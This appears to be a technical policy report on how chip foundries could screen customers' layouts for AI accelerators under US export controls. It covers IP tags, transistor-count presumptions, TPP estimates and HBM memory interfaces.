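Some vendors label their blocks by writing identifying data into a layer of the layout file that manufacturing does not use, following a tagging standard from an industry group called VSIA. TSMC announced that it would read these tags from incoming designs. Its immediate purposes were to calculate royalties and to warn customers, before it made any masks, if they had used an outdated version of a block. The 2006 revision of the standard required entries including the block's owner, technology, date and time (GlobeNewswire, 2006).

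TSMC still keeps such records. Its *IP Alliance* page describes its own extended version of the tag, which draws on the database of customers' tape-outs to show how blocks are used. AnandTech's *TSMC*, an article on the company's partner programme, explains that customers can see how many others have adopted a block, how many tape-outs have included it and how many of those went into production. The foundry therefore already searches layouts for known blocks and stores the results. It would need little new technology to flag a design that contains a particular block, such as an HBM interface.

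Tags on licensed blocks give limited evidence of a chip's function. Licensed blocks are often memories and interfaces, and the interfaces also appear in other products. An accelerator's matrix unit is often the designer's own work and carries no tag. Soft blocks, which are supplied as source code, are another gap. Accellera's Intellectual Property (IP) Tagging Working Group set out to make them identifiable in the final layout, but the group is now inactive.

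A dishonest customer could also delete the tag layer, but that would not hide a block supplied as finished layout, because its shapes are the same in every chip that uses it. The foundry could search for those shapes, or it could merge the block into the design on the customer's behalf, as TSMC does for some products.

### Comparison with earlier designs

Unlike outside analysts, a foundry has an archive of other customers' layouts. TSMC reportedly refused one order because the chip resembled a Huawei design. How easily a computer could detect such a resemblance depends on how the two layouts came to be similar.

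If someone resubmits an old layout under a new name, the foundry can easily compare the two. The window-by-window signatures that Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault suggest would show that most of the layout matches, even if one corner of the die had changed, because the other windows would keep their signatures.

If the customer instead runs the same logic through the layout software again, or moves it to another node, nearly every shape changes, so the foundry has to compare netlists. *GNN4IP* (2021) does this to detect stolen designs, using a neural network to assess how similar two circuits are without relying on a watermark or other signature.

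It is difficult to decide how similar two designs must be to count as a match. Cai and colleagues, who used a comparable score for another purpose, found that circuits derived from one processor system scored 0.84 on average against that system and 0.77 against an unrelated one. A gap that narrow would produce many false alarms in an archive of thousands of designs. A method trained specifically for matching should do better, but foundry customers all use similar processors, memories and interfaces. Comparing only the blocks that cover the most area would remove some of this background similarity.

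Comparison also works only for designs the foundry has seen. A start-up's first accelerator may not resemble anything in its archive, and only a rival foundry may have the files for a barred company's latest chip.

### Chips that look like accelerators

None of the experiments above tested whether these less demanding methods can tell accelerators from other large chips, the distinction that matters most here. The table is therefore based on how such chips are usually built.

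| Chip | Resemblance in the floor plan | What one repeated block contains |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chip | Many identical processors with memory beside them | Multipliers, often matrix units, plus circuits for drawing images |
| Bitcoin miner | One small tile covers almost the whole die | Adders and bit rotations, with no multipliers and hardly any memory |
| Network switch | A very large die with a great deal of memory | Buffers and lookup tables for data packets, with few multipliers |
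| Programmable chip (FPGA) | Regular columns of logic, memory and multipliers | Configurable cells that have no fixed function |
| Server processor | Repeated cores and large memories | A lot of irregular control logic for each group of multipliers |

The Bitcoin miner is the easiest to rule out. Its floor plan is even more repetitive than an accelerator's, so a program that only counted copies would flag it. But the netlist of one tile would identify it, because the tile computes the standard function SHA-256. ReGDS recovered the gates of a SHA-256 circuit with about 87,000 transistors in under three seconds.

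A program that measured only memory or die size could mistake a network switch for an accelerator. The tags in the layout file might not help, since both kinds of chip can contain the same licensed high-speed links. The lack of large multiplier arrays is better evidence that the chip is not an accelerator.

Some recent server processors include matrix units, so finding one does not make a chip an accelerator. To tell the two apart, the foundry has to work out the number of multiply-accumulates per clock cycle for each square millimetre of die, weighted by bit length. This figure would normally be much lower for a server processor than for an accelerator, because so much of each core goes to fetching and scheduling instructions.

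An FPGA's function is harder to infer from its layout. Karadağ and colleagues explain that the chip loads its configuration from a file each time it is switched on, and that the file can make it act as almost any digital circuit. The foundry could recover the netlist perfectly and learn only that the chip is programmable. Its built-in multipliers limit much of its arithmetic, but a user can apply them to radar, telephone networks or neural networks.

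Graphics chips are the hardest to classify, because many of them can do an accelerator's work. Gaming chips use matrix units to sharpen images, and the same units can run language models. Display outputs and image-drawing circuits suggest a gaming product, but the chip could still be used in a data centre. A foundry can report how much matrix hardware the die contains, but the layout does not show the intended market, which also matters under 3A090 for some chips.

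### What a perfect netlist leaves open

Suppose a foundry has identified the matrix units and counted them correctly. It then knows how many multiply-accumulates the die can perform in one clock cycle, but TPP also depends on how many cycles there are in a second:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per cycle × clock rate in terahertz × bit length

Each of the H100's 144 processor blocks can perform 2,048 multiply-accumulates per cycle on 16-bit numbers, or 294,912 for the full die. At 1.83 gigahertz, the die's total processing performance (TPP) would be about 17,300. To make the same die appear to fall below 4,800, a customer would have to declare a clock rate of about 0.5 gigahertz.

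The foundry can test that claim, up to a point. A clock cycle must be long enough for a signal to pass through the slowest chain of gates between two flip-flops. The netlist shows the chains, the layout shows the wire lengths, and the foundry knows how fast its transistors switch, so it could estimate the highest clock rate at which the circuit would work. If the estimate were 1.8 gigahertz and the customer had declared 0.5, the foundry would have grounds to ask why. But the customer may have an honest reason, since slower chips use less power, and the layout doesn't determine how fast the customer will run the finished chip.

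Disabled units cause a similar uncertainty. The version of the H100 with a TPP of about 15,800 uses only 132 of its 144 blocks, because Nvidia allows for manufacturing defects in some of them. Companies usually switch off such units after testing, often by burning tiny fuses on the die. The layout shows the fuses but not which ones the customer will burn. A customer that says it will disable half the die may or may not do so.

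Firmware may also limit the clock rate or block certain operations until the customer replaces it. The layout contains almost nothing about the buyer. The companies named in its tags own the licensed blocks, and they may know no more than the foundry about who will receive the chip.

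## Die size and transistor count as a measure of performance

The 2025 foundry rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on an estimate of how many transistors the finished part contains, which is cruder than asking foundries to look for matrix units in their customers' layouts. A foundry can make this estimate in seconds from the die's size and the process it used. But transistor count is a weak guide to performance, because some accelerators deliver nearly thirty times as much performance per transistor as a large laptop processor.

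### The definition and the limits

The rule starts from a presumption. If a foundry or OSAT exports a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must treat the chip as a data-centre product controlled under 3A090.a. A low transistor count is one way to overcome the presumption. The February 2025 correction from the Bureau of Industry and Security defines the count for a single die:

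Approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area in square millimetres

Transistor density here means the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, regardless of how many the customer's design uses. The limits apply to the aggregated approximated transistor count, which is the total for the finished package, so two dies of 20 billion transistors each count as 40 billion. That total can sensibly include only logic transistors, because one 16-gigabyte HBM stack has more than 130 billion memory cells, each with a transistor, and no package with HBM could stay within the limits if they counted.

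BIS lets foundries choose how to determine a die's transistor count. They can multiply transistor density by die area, which BIS concedes may give a figure well above the true one. If even that figure is under the limit, BIS considers the matter settled. For close cases, the foundry can run standard verification software on the layout file to count the transistors, both active and passive.

The chip overcomes the presumption if the total for the package is:

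- below 30 billion, with or without HBM
- below 35 billion without HBM, for exports completed in 2027
- below 40 billion without HBM, for exports completed in 2029 or later

The text gives no separate figure for 2028. It also almost certainly contains a drafting error. A later paragraph describes the chips that foundries must still presume to be controlled as having transistor counts "below" the limits, where the January preamble has "exceeding". Read literally, the paragraph would apply the presumption to the small chips that the rest of the note clears. The February correction reprinted the error.

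Since 19 November 2026, a low count no longer helps designers based or owned in China and certain other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

### Why BIS chose a figure the foundry can compute

BIS had already used transistor counts as a warning sign in October 2023, when it told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer said about its performance.

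The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) called the warning sign helpful but asked instead for a published list of suspect companies that exporters could load into their screening software. A list is easier to use, but it would not have helped against a front customer registered the month before.

BIS found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds, and that foundries had no guidance for checking customers' claims about these chips.

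In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted "verifiable technical metrics" in place of customers' claims. A foundry can confirm the transistor count with whoever packages the chip. The area method also works when a contract forbids analysis of the design file, since the foundry can know the die's size without studying the design. These are good reasons to choose a figure that is hard to fake, but they are not evidence that it tracks performance.

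### From die area to a count

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, puts the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator at about 665 mm² each. Many of them reportedly came from TSMC. Published estimates for TSMC's first 7-nanometre process are near 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so one die counts as:

665 × 91 million ≈ 60.5 billion

That is twice the present limit and also above the old warning sign of 50 billion transistors. The pair counts as 121 billion. A foundry could make this calculation without knowing anything about the circuit.

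The formula's least reliable input is transistor density. The rule doesn't list densities, so each foundry supplies its own, and the published figures assume a standard mix of simple gates that few real chips match. The formula usually overestimates the transistor count of large accelerators. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion transistors, but the formula gives about 75 billion. The H100 has 80 billion, and the formula gives about 112 billion at a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre.

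The estimate can also be too low. *Epiphany-V* (2016) lists several 16-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's P100, which has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 mm², or 25 million per square millimetre. The Epiphany-V itself, an experimental chip with 1,024 small processors, is made on the same TSMC process but has 4.5 billion transistors on 117 mm², or 38 million per square millimetre. The usual estimate for that process is 29 million, which would give the Epiphany-V only 3.4 billion transistors, a quarter too few. Much of the chip is memory, whose cells pack more tightly than logic. BIS's assurance that the true count will not exceed the estimate therefore holds only if the foundry uses a density high enough for memory.

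The table shows roughly how large the logic in a package can be before it reaches each limit. The 3-nanometre density is Epoch AI's figure for TSMC's N3P process, and the other densities are common estimates for TSMC processes.

| Node | Density (millions per mm²) | Area at 30 billion | Area at 35 billion | Area at 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
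| 7 nm | 91 | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |
| 3 nm | 224 | 134 mm² | 156 mm² | 179 mm² |

Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than about 850 mm², so by this formula no single 16-nanometre die can reach 30 billion transistors. A product with that many needs several dies. One example is the Xilinx VU19P, a programmable chip with 35 billion transistors.

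The limit is close to the transistor count of an ordinary 3-nanometre phone processor. MediaTek's Dimensity 9400, from 2024, has 29.1 billion transistors. BIS probably raised the later limits for chips without HBM because everyday products gain transistors with each generation.

A node's name does not determine its transistor density. Epoch AI classes the N+3 process of SMIC, China's leading foundry, as 7-nanometre technology and puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the largest die with fewer than 30 billion transistors would be 265 mm² instead of 330 mm².

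### How closely the count follows performance

The next table compares real chips, using published transistor counts and speeds without zero-skipping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the H100's transistor count as 80 billion, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the H100's TPP as a unit of computing capacity. The B300's TPP is calculated from Epoch AI's figure for its 4-bit speed. Its area is the figure that *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) gives for the B200, a close relative. The M1 Max's TPP is an estimate that adds together the TPP of its graphics and neural processors.

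| Chip | Type | Transistors (billions) | Area (mm²) | TPP | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Accelerator | 208 | about 1,600 | 54,000 | 260 |
| Groq LPU, first generation | Accelerator | 26.8 | 725 | 6,000 | 224 |
| Google TPU v4 | Accelerator | 22 | under 600 | 4,400 | 200 |
| Nvidia H100 | Accelerator | 80 | 814 | 15,824 | 198 |
| Nvidia A100 | Accelerator | 54.2 | 826 | 4,992 | 92 |
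| Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 35.8 | 295 | 2,570 | 72 |
| Nvidia H20 | Accelerator | 80 | 814 | 2,368 | 30 |
| Apple M1 Max | Laptop | 57 | about 430 | about 500 | 9 |

If a chip has exactly 30 billion transistors, these ratios imply a TPP anywhere from about 270 to 7,800. The 3A090.a threshold of 4,800 is well inside that range. Companies do not all count transistors the same way, but differences in counting method could not account for a spread this wide.

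Transistor count doesn't determine TPP, mainly because TPP depends on multipliers, which use only part of a chip's transistors. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* puts the B200's computing area at 737 mm² out of 1,600. The rest goes to memory, links to other chips and supporting circuits. On-chip memory takes especially many transistors, since a standard cell needs six for each bit. The Groq chip's memory, about 230 megabytes, takes some 11 billion of its 26.8 billion transistors.

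Performance also depends on how fast a chip computes in each number format. The B200 and B300 both have 208 billion transistors, but the B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's 36,000 because Nvidia sped up its 4-bit arithmetic.

The ratio of TPP to transistor count has also risen over time. The P100 of 2016 performs 4.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 300, or 20 per billion transistors. The H100's ratio is ten times as high. Rubin, which Nvidia introduced in 2026, has 336 billion transistors and a TPP of about 140,000 at 8 bits, or more than 400 per billion. A fixed limit on transistors therefore allows more performance with every generation, and BIS has scheduled its limit for chips without HBM to rise.

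### False alarms

The M1 Max is a clear false alarm, with nearly twice the permitted number of transistors but about a tenth of the controlled performance. Server processors can cause false alarms too. Alibaba's Yitian 710, from 2021, has 60 billion transistors, but they make up 128 general-purpose cores and their memory. A rough calculation from the width of its arithmetic instructions gives a TPP of around 400. Nvidia's Spectrum-4 network switch has 100 billion transistors and moves data packets, which takes almost no multiplication.

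Gaming chips are harder to classify. The RTX 4070 Ti has a TPP of 2,570 and a performance density of 8.7, so it would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia sold it for data centres. It is excluded only because Nvidia designs and markets it for games.

A false alarm has little effect on large Western designers. Apple and Nvidia are on BIS's approved list, so the foundry can rely on their own datasheets. Smaller companies have to rely on the transistor count. Lee (2026), writing in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status used this route. If their chips are too big, the foundry needs a licence for a harmless product. Lin and Harithas, writing for CSIS, warned that exports of chips well below the performance limits could fail because they lacked a reliable attestation.

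BIS expected the burden to be small, estimating that the January 2025 rule as a whole would add 375 licence applications a year. Many chips do pass. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, had TSMC make its XRING O1 phone processor at 3 nanometres, with 19 billion transistors on 109 mm². Even at the N3P density, the chip counts as having only about 24 billion transistors. The count worked as intended for chips like this until the November 2026 rule closed the route to Chinese designers.

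A foundry could resolve many false alarms from the layout, but the rule does not allow layout evidence to overcome the presumption. The presumption can be overcome with performance figures from an approved or authorised designer, or with a transistor count.

### Misses

Chips that pass the count but exceed the performance limits are the more serious failure, given what the rule is for. Suppose a customer orders a smaller 5-nanometre die with the H100's performance density of about 19.4. At 217 mm² the die counts as 30 billion transistors, and its TPP is:

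217 × 19.4 ≈ 4,200

If the die were very slightly smaller, it would pass the transistor-count test. But a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is controlled once its performance density reaches 5.92, and this die has more than three times that density. Any data-centre die of this size with a TPP of at least 1,600 would meet the density condition, so the transistor count misses controlled dies with TPPs from 1,600 up to 4,200.

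The gap is wider for chips without HBM because their limits are higher. On the same assumption, the 254 mm² die that counts as 35 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 4,900, and the 290 mm² die that counts as 40 billion about 5,600. Both exceed 4,800, the level at which 3A090.a applies regardless of performance density.

Two accelerators in the table show that the problem does not depend on this calculation. One can object that an H100 would not shrink so neatly, since links to memory and other chips take up a larger share of a small die and leave less room for arithmetic. Without HBM, many workloads would also fall short of the rated speed.

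Groq's chip has a TPP of 6,000 but only 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM. Its large area does not reveal its performance either, because it uses an old 14-nanometre process. At typical densities for that generation, the formula also gives a count below 30 billion transistors.

Google's TPU v4, a 7-nanometre chip on which Google has trained large language models, has a TPP of 4,400 and a performance density of at least 7.3, enough for 3A090.a. If the die is close to 600 mm², multiplying its area by the process's transistor density gives about 55 billion transistors, and the chip fails the test. If the foundry counts from the layout file instead, it finds about 22 billion, and the chip passes even with HBM. Google is an approved designer and does not need the count. A less reputable customer with a similar chip would have good reason to ask the foundry for the more precise method. BIS meant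 that method for borderline cases, but it weakens the test for dies with loosely packed transistors.

Density and transistor count constrain each other to some extent. A designer might try to lower a chip's performance density by adding silicon that does no arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) confirms that on-chip memory and every level of a stack of logic dies count towards the die area, while HBM does not, so padding does reduce the density. But to get the 217 mm² die below 5.92 this way, the designer would have to enlarge it to more than 710 mm², and it would then count as 98 billion transistors.

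Attesting to a transistor count below the limit removes the presumption that the foundry or OSAT would otherwise have to apply, but the chip may still fall under 3A090.a, which is defined only by TPP and performance density. A data-centre chip with 25 billion transistors and a TPP of 6,000, for example, is still controlled. If the foundry learns the chip's true performance, perhaps from a brochure, it can no longer rely on the count. The designer needs a licence for its own exports in any case.

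The presumption that a die is an accelerator applies only to foundries and OSATs. Even if a foundry cannot overcome the presumption for a laptop processor with 57 billion transistors, a company that later exports the laptop classifies the processor by its real performance.

### One die, several ratings

Nvidia made the H20 for China after the 2023 controls. It has the same transistor count as the H100 because they come from the same chip design. But the H20's TPP is 2,368, about 15% of the H100's, and its performance density is 2.9.

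The H20 was designed to fall just outside the limits of 3A090.b, the tier below 3A090.a. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives those limits. A data-centre chip falls into the tier if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 misses the first condition by 32 points of TPP and the second by about a tenth of the density limit.

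Switching off parts of the die explains only some of the H20's reduction in total processing performance (TPP) from the H100. The H20 reportedly has 78 active processor blocks, against 132 in the H100. At the H100's speed, those 78 blocks would have a TPP of about 9,350, so Nvidia must also have slowed their matrix units. Using the area formula, the foundry would calculate about 112 billion transistors for either product.

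Nvidia can also sell this silicon with better memory. The H200 has the H100's computing power and more HBM, and the Bureau of Industry and Security now considers H200 sales to China case by case. The same processor design therefore appears in products with very different ratings and different treatment under the export rules.

A slower product can be controlled when a faster one with the same die is not. Nvidia uses the die from the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, in the L4, a server card with a TPP of about 1,940. The L4's performance density is 6.6, so 3A090.a covers it, while the faster RTX 4070 Ti is exempt.

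Nvidia publishes these ratings, and thousands of customers can test them. A foundry has less evidence for an unknown designer's ratings. To be cautious, it could rate every die as if all its units ran at full speed. That rule would be hard for a dishonest customer to evade, but it would also treat the H20 as an H100. Relying on the manufacturer's claimed rate, as BIS does, at least accounts for the real limits of honest designers' chips.

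### Objections and alternatives

In its 2025 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors altogether, since they were unlikely to be useful for training AI. If BIS was worried about small chips with HBM, the association was willing to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct connection between dies.

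The safety of a 10-billion-transistor exemption depends on how the foundry counts transistors. At 5 nanometres, the area formula gives 10 billion transistors for a die of about 72 mm². With the H100's performance density, that die would have a TPP of about 1,400, which is below every 3A090.a threshold. But a die with 10 billion transistors counted from its layout could reach a TPP of 2,000 if its design were as efficient as the TPU v4, and its performance density would be high enough for it to be controlled. An exemption based on the area formula would be much easier to defend, at least for that generation of chips, but it would need regular revision as performance per transistor rises.

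The association also wanted BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the count. Designers add them so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. BIS's reference to "active and passive" transistors leaves it unclear whether they count. The request seems reasonable, because dummy transistors do no computing and a foundry can recognise them by their lack of connections. Excluding them would make no difference to a foundry that uses the area formula.

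Two other requests concern chips that customers do not sell. Foundries make test chips to check their own processes, and the association asked BIS to exempt these even if an OSAT packages and returns them. For prototypes on shared wafers, it offered a cap of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per production run for each end user. This cap would keep quantities too small for a large AI system, though a customer could join several runs or order under several names.

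In its 2024 comments, the association proposed a better remedy for gaming chips, an exemption for mass-market products. These are products that shops sell from stock to anyone and that buyers can install without much help. Exporters would not have to argue about what the designer intended. But the exemption would also cover powerful cards that a buyer could collect by the thousand for a data centre, and a foundry could hardly apply it to a new chip that no shop sells yet.

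BIS has also asked industry about technical features that might exempt a chip from the controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys one candidate, circuits that meter how much computing a chip does, and estimates that they would take up less than 1% of the H100's die area. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that such mechanisms would drive buyers away from US chips for fear of surveillance. A foundry also can't rely on metering circuits to expose a customer who lies about a chip's performance, because that customer won't include them voluntarily.

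A more direct measure would be the die's maximum TPP, estimated by the foundry from the layout. This would flag the Groq chip and the TPU v4 but not the network switch or the laptop processor. It could not distinguish an H20 from an H100. Foundries would also have to analyse their customers' designs closely, and BIS chose the transistor count to avoid that.

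## What memory interfaces and packaging reveal

A foundry can find an accelerator's memory connections more easily than it can analyse the matrix units. Most large accelerators connect to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through circuits that fill a long strip at the edge of the die, and a foundry can recognise those circuits without working out what the rest of the chip computes. But some other chips also use HBM, several AI chips don't, and in some multi-die products the compute die has no memory interface.

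### How a processor connects to HBM

At the bottom of each HBM stack is a base die, which exchanges data with the processor. The stack's speed comes mainly from the number of wires. An ordinary PC memory module has 64 data wires. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 and an HBM4 stack has 2,048, as Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains. The amount of data a stack can deliver each second follows from this:

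Bandwidth per stack (bytes per second) = data wires × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

An HBM3 stack delivers about 820 gigabytes per second when each wire carries 6.4 billion bits per second, and an HBM4 stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second when each wire carries 8 billion.

Ordinary packages cannot fit that many wires into the space. Contacts on a standard package base, called an organic substrate, are 150 to 200 micrometres apart, according to *PlaceIT* (2025), a paper on connecting chiplets. HBM uses much smaller contacts called microbumps, which Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* puts at around 40 micrometres apart. At that spacing, 14 to 25 times as many contacts fit in the same area.

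The processor and the memory therefore sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries very fine wiring, or over a smaller silicon bridge. *Occamy* (2025) gives the dimensions for a research processor with HBM2E, an earlier generation. The wires are 2.5 micrometres wide, repeat every 4.1 micrometres, and are at most 4.9 millimetres long. They fill nearly all the available space between processor and memory. Because the wires must be so short, each stack has to sit right beside the processor, and the processor's interface circuits have to be at the edge of its die.

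Those circuits, called a PHY (short for physical layer), send and receive the signals and keep them synchronized. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) uses a footprint of 8 by 2.5 mm for an HBM4 PHY. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) allows about 15 mm of die edge for each HBM4 stack, perhaps because the stack is wider than the PHY. According to *MemExplorer*, designers typically reserve two edges for memory, and the longest edge that lithography machines can print is 33 mm. That leaves room for about four stacks per die, the same number as on each of the two dies in Nvidia's Blackwell.

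### What the layout file shows

The processor's layout file contains the PHY, the pads for the microbumps, and the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes. It does not contain the memory or the interposer. The interposer has its own layout file, which goes to whichever company manufactures it.

Many designers buy the PHY. Synopsys' *HBM4 PHY* describes one that the company supplies as finished GDSII layout, and Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY in TSMC (N6)* lists one for TSMC's 6-nanometre process. A foundry can search for these blocks by their shapes.

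A designer who draws a PHY from scratch has limited freedom to disguise it, because the memory at the other end follows a published standard. HBM4 has 32 channels of 64 bits each, so the PHY contains 32 sets of nearly identical circuits. The positions of the memory's contacts are also fixed, and Synopsys designed its PHY for a similar bump pattern because this gives the shortest wires. A foundry would therefore see a long block at the edge of the die, many repeated channels and a dense, regular grid of pads, a combination that few other interfaces have.

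The pads alone are weaker evidence, because links between chiplets can also use microbumps. But those links usually consist of much smaller modules. In Yogananda and Li's figures, a module with 64 wires in each direction measures 0.39 by 1.59 mm.

The foundry can also count the PHYs, which gives the maximum number of memory stacks but not always the number in the product. Nvidia's H100 die supports six stacks. The H100 product uses five, for 3.35 TB/s, while the H200 uses all six with faster memory, for 4.8 TB/s.

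### Chips with HBM that are not AI accelerators

Synopsys markets its PHY for networking, scientific computing and high-end graphics as well as AI. Fujitsu's A64FX, the processor in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, has four HBM2 stacks and general-purpose cores. AMD sold a gaming card with HBM2, the Radeon VII, in 2019, and its Versal HBM series combines programmable logic with HBM2E. Broadcom's Jericho2, a router chip, uses HBM to store data packets waiting to go out.

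Other chips that use HBM are far less common than AI accelerators, which use the great majority of the HBM now produced. If an unfamiliar company's design at an advanced node has an HBM interface, the chip is therefore most likely an accelerator. Several interfaces make this more likely, because networking and programmable chips often have only one or two HBM stacks.

A foundry could not use memory to tell the A64FX, a supercomputer processor, from Huawei's original Ascend 910 accelerator. Both have four memory stacks and similar bandwidth, roughly 1 TB/s for the A64FX and 1.2 TB/s for the Ascend. The foundry could tell them apart by the amount of multiplier hardware on the die, since the A64FX's published speed gives it a TPP of only about 216, compared with about 4,100 for the Ascend.

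HBM in a package may not serve the logic die. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that suppliers shipped HBM attached to non-working chips to buyers in China who wanted the memory.

### AI chips without HBM

A language model has to read nearly all of its parameters to generate each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes. A chip that reads memory at 3.35 TB/s can read the whole model about 48 times a second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second for one user. At 0.2 TB/s, the limit is about three. A chip serving many users at once can use each read for all of them, but memory still limits its output.

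Slower memory matters much less when the chip is reading a user's prompt, a stage engineers call prefill, because the chip can process many words together and does far more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Other AI models, such as those that recognise images, are small enough to need little bandwidth. The table compares accelerators with two of the non-AI chips above.

| Chip | Main use | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
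|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu A64FX | Supercomputing | HBM2 | 1.0 |
| AMD Radeon VII | Gaming | HBM2 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | AI training and use | HBM3 | 3.35 |
| AMD MI300X | AI training and use | HBM3 | 5.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | AI, mainly prefill | Probably similar to phone memory | 1.6 |
| Nvidia L4 | AI use and video | GDDR6 graphics memory | 0.3 |
| Meta MTIA, second generation | Recommender systems | LPDDR5 phone and laptop memory | 0.2 |
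| Groq LPU, first generation | Language models | On the die | 80 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | AI training and use | On a wafer-sized chip | 21,000 |

The L4 and the MTIA use memory that is common in other products, so a foundry can infer little about their end use from their memory interfaces. Epoch AI infers that the Ascend 950PR has no conventional HBM either, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. Huawei has trouble getting HBM, and has tailored this chip to the stage that needs it least.

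Getting high bandwidth from ordinary memory takes up a lot of die edge. According to Wu and colleagues, a package of LPDDR5X, a memory used in phones and laptops, provides 76.8 GB/s and takes up about 4.1 mm of edge. Matching one HBM3E stack, at 1 TB/s, would take 13 of these packages and about 53 mm of edge, compared with 11 mm for the stack. A foundry that found LPDDR5X interfaces around most of a large die would have reason to suspect an accelerator, since phones and laptops need only a few.

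The export rules may still class such memory as HBM, because BIS defines HBM as memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per mm². The 950PR's memory, at 1,600 GB/s, would meet the definition if its packages covered less than 800 mm² in total, but Huawei has not published their size. The classification matters for other companies' chips because BIS will allow chips without HBM a higher transistor count from 2027.

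Groq and Cerebras avoid external memory because memory on the die is extremely fast. It is also small, so a 70-gigabyte model needs roughly 300 of the first Groq chips. Nvidia now combines the two approaches. According to Wu and colleagues, its Vera Rubin platform runs prefill on Rubin chips with HBM4 and generates the answer on Groq 3 LPX processors, which have no memory beside them in the package. Together, the LPX processors hold 128 gigabytes and reach 40,000 TB/s. A foundry that screened only for HBM would flag the Rubin chips and pass the LPX processors, although both run the same model.

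An HBM interface is good evidence that a chip is an accelerator. Some accelerators don't use HBM, however, so a foundry that finds no such interface still has to check for large arrays of multipliers.

### When the memory interface is on another die

Chiplets can put a processor's compute units and memory interfaces on separate dies, but Huawei's original Ascend 910 largely keeps them together. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* lists its parts as a compute die called Virtuvian, an input/output die called Nimbus, and four HBM stacks. Huawei's own drawings from 2019 show the stacks along the sides of the compute die. HBM's wires can be only a few millimetres long, so the memory interfaces are almost certainly on that die. A foundry with only the compute die's layout would see both the matrix units and the HBM interfaces.

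AMD's MI300X, from 2023, has eight compute dies stacked on four input/output dies. The compute dies contain the matrix units and send data down through thousands of vertical connections. The lower dies contain the HBM interfaces, and each serves two memory stacks. TSMC makes both types of die and assembles them, so it can see the whole product. If a different foundry had made each type, one would have seen a layout full of matrix units with no memory interface, and the other a layout with HBM interfaces and hardly any arithmetic units.

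The lower die would be harder to interpret. AMD uses the same design in the MI300A, a supercomputer chip that replaces two of the eight compute dies with three dies of ordinary processor cores. AMD reportedly also uses the design in a chip for Microsoft's cloud that has only processor cores. A foundry that made just the lower die could not tell which product it was for.

The compute die's end use is easier to infer because its matrix units are visible whatever the die connects to. But the foundry cannot see how many of these dies will share a package. One die has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,600, while the MI300X, which contains eight, has a TPP of about 20,900.

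This uncertainty can arise even with ordinary architectures. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies that fit either the Ascend 910B, which has one compute die, or the 910C, which has two. Huawei's newer 950PR and 950DT also share a compute die, according to Epoch AI. The 950DT has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, two and a half times as much as the 950PR, so a foundry that understood the die perfectly might still not know which memory it will get.

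### HBM without the usual interface

New forms of HBM will change what foundries should look for. Some designers are replacing the wide HBM connection with a narrower, faster die-to-die link. In Yogananda and Li's model of this for HBM4, the link needs 1,024 data wires instead of 2,048 and would take up 61% less of the die's edge, about 3 mm per stack instead of 8. In the most extreme version, the whole memory controller moves to the stack's base die, which frees nearly 17 mm² of the processor per stack.

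These savings come from simulations and estimated block sizes, but designers still have a real engineering reason to use such a link. The foundry should not treat it as suspicious in itself. A die without an HBM PHY may still use HBM, since the link could lead to memory, a network chiplet or another compute die. The link's capacity at least limits the memory bandwidth that can pass through it.

A memory controller missing from the processor die may be on the memory stack's base die instead. Memory makers are moving HBM4 base dies to logic processes, and one recent stack has a base die made at 4 nanometres. A foundry may therefore manufacture the controller for a stack whose processor comes from a competitor. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) describes a more radical design, with computing units inside the memory stacks and no central processor. Each unit connects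 vertically to its memory, so the design has no conventional HBM PHY.

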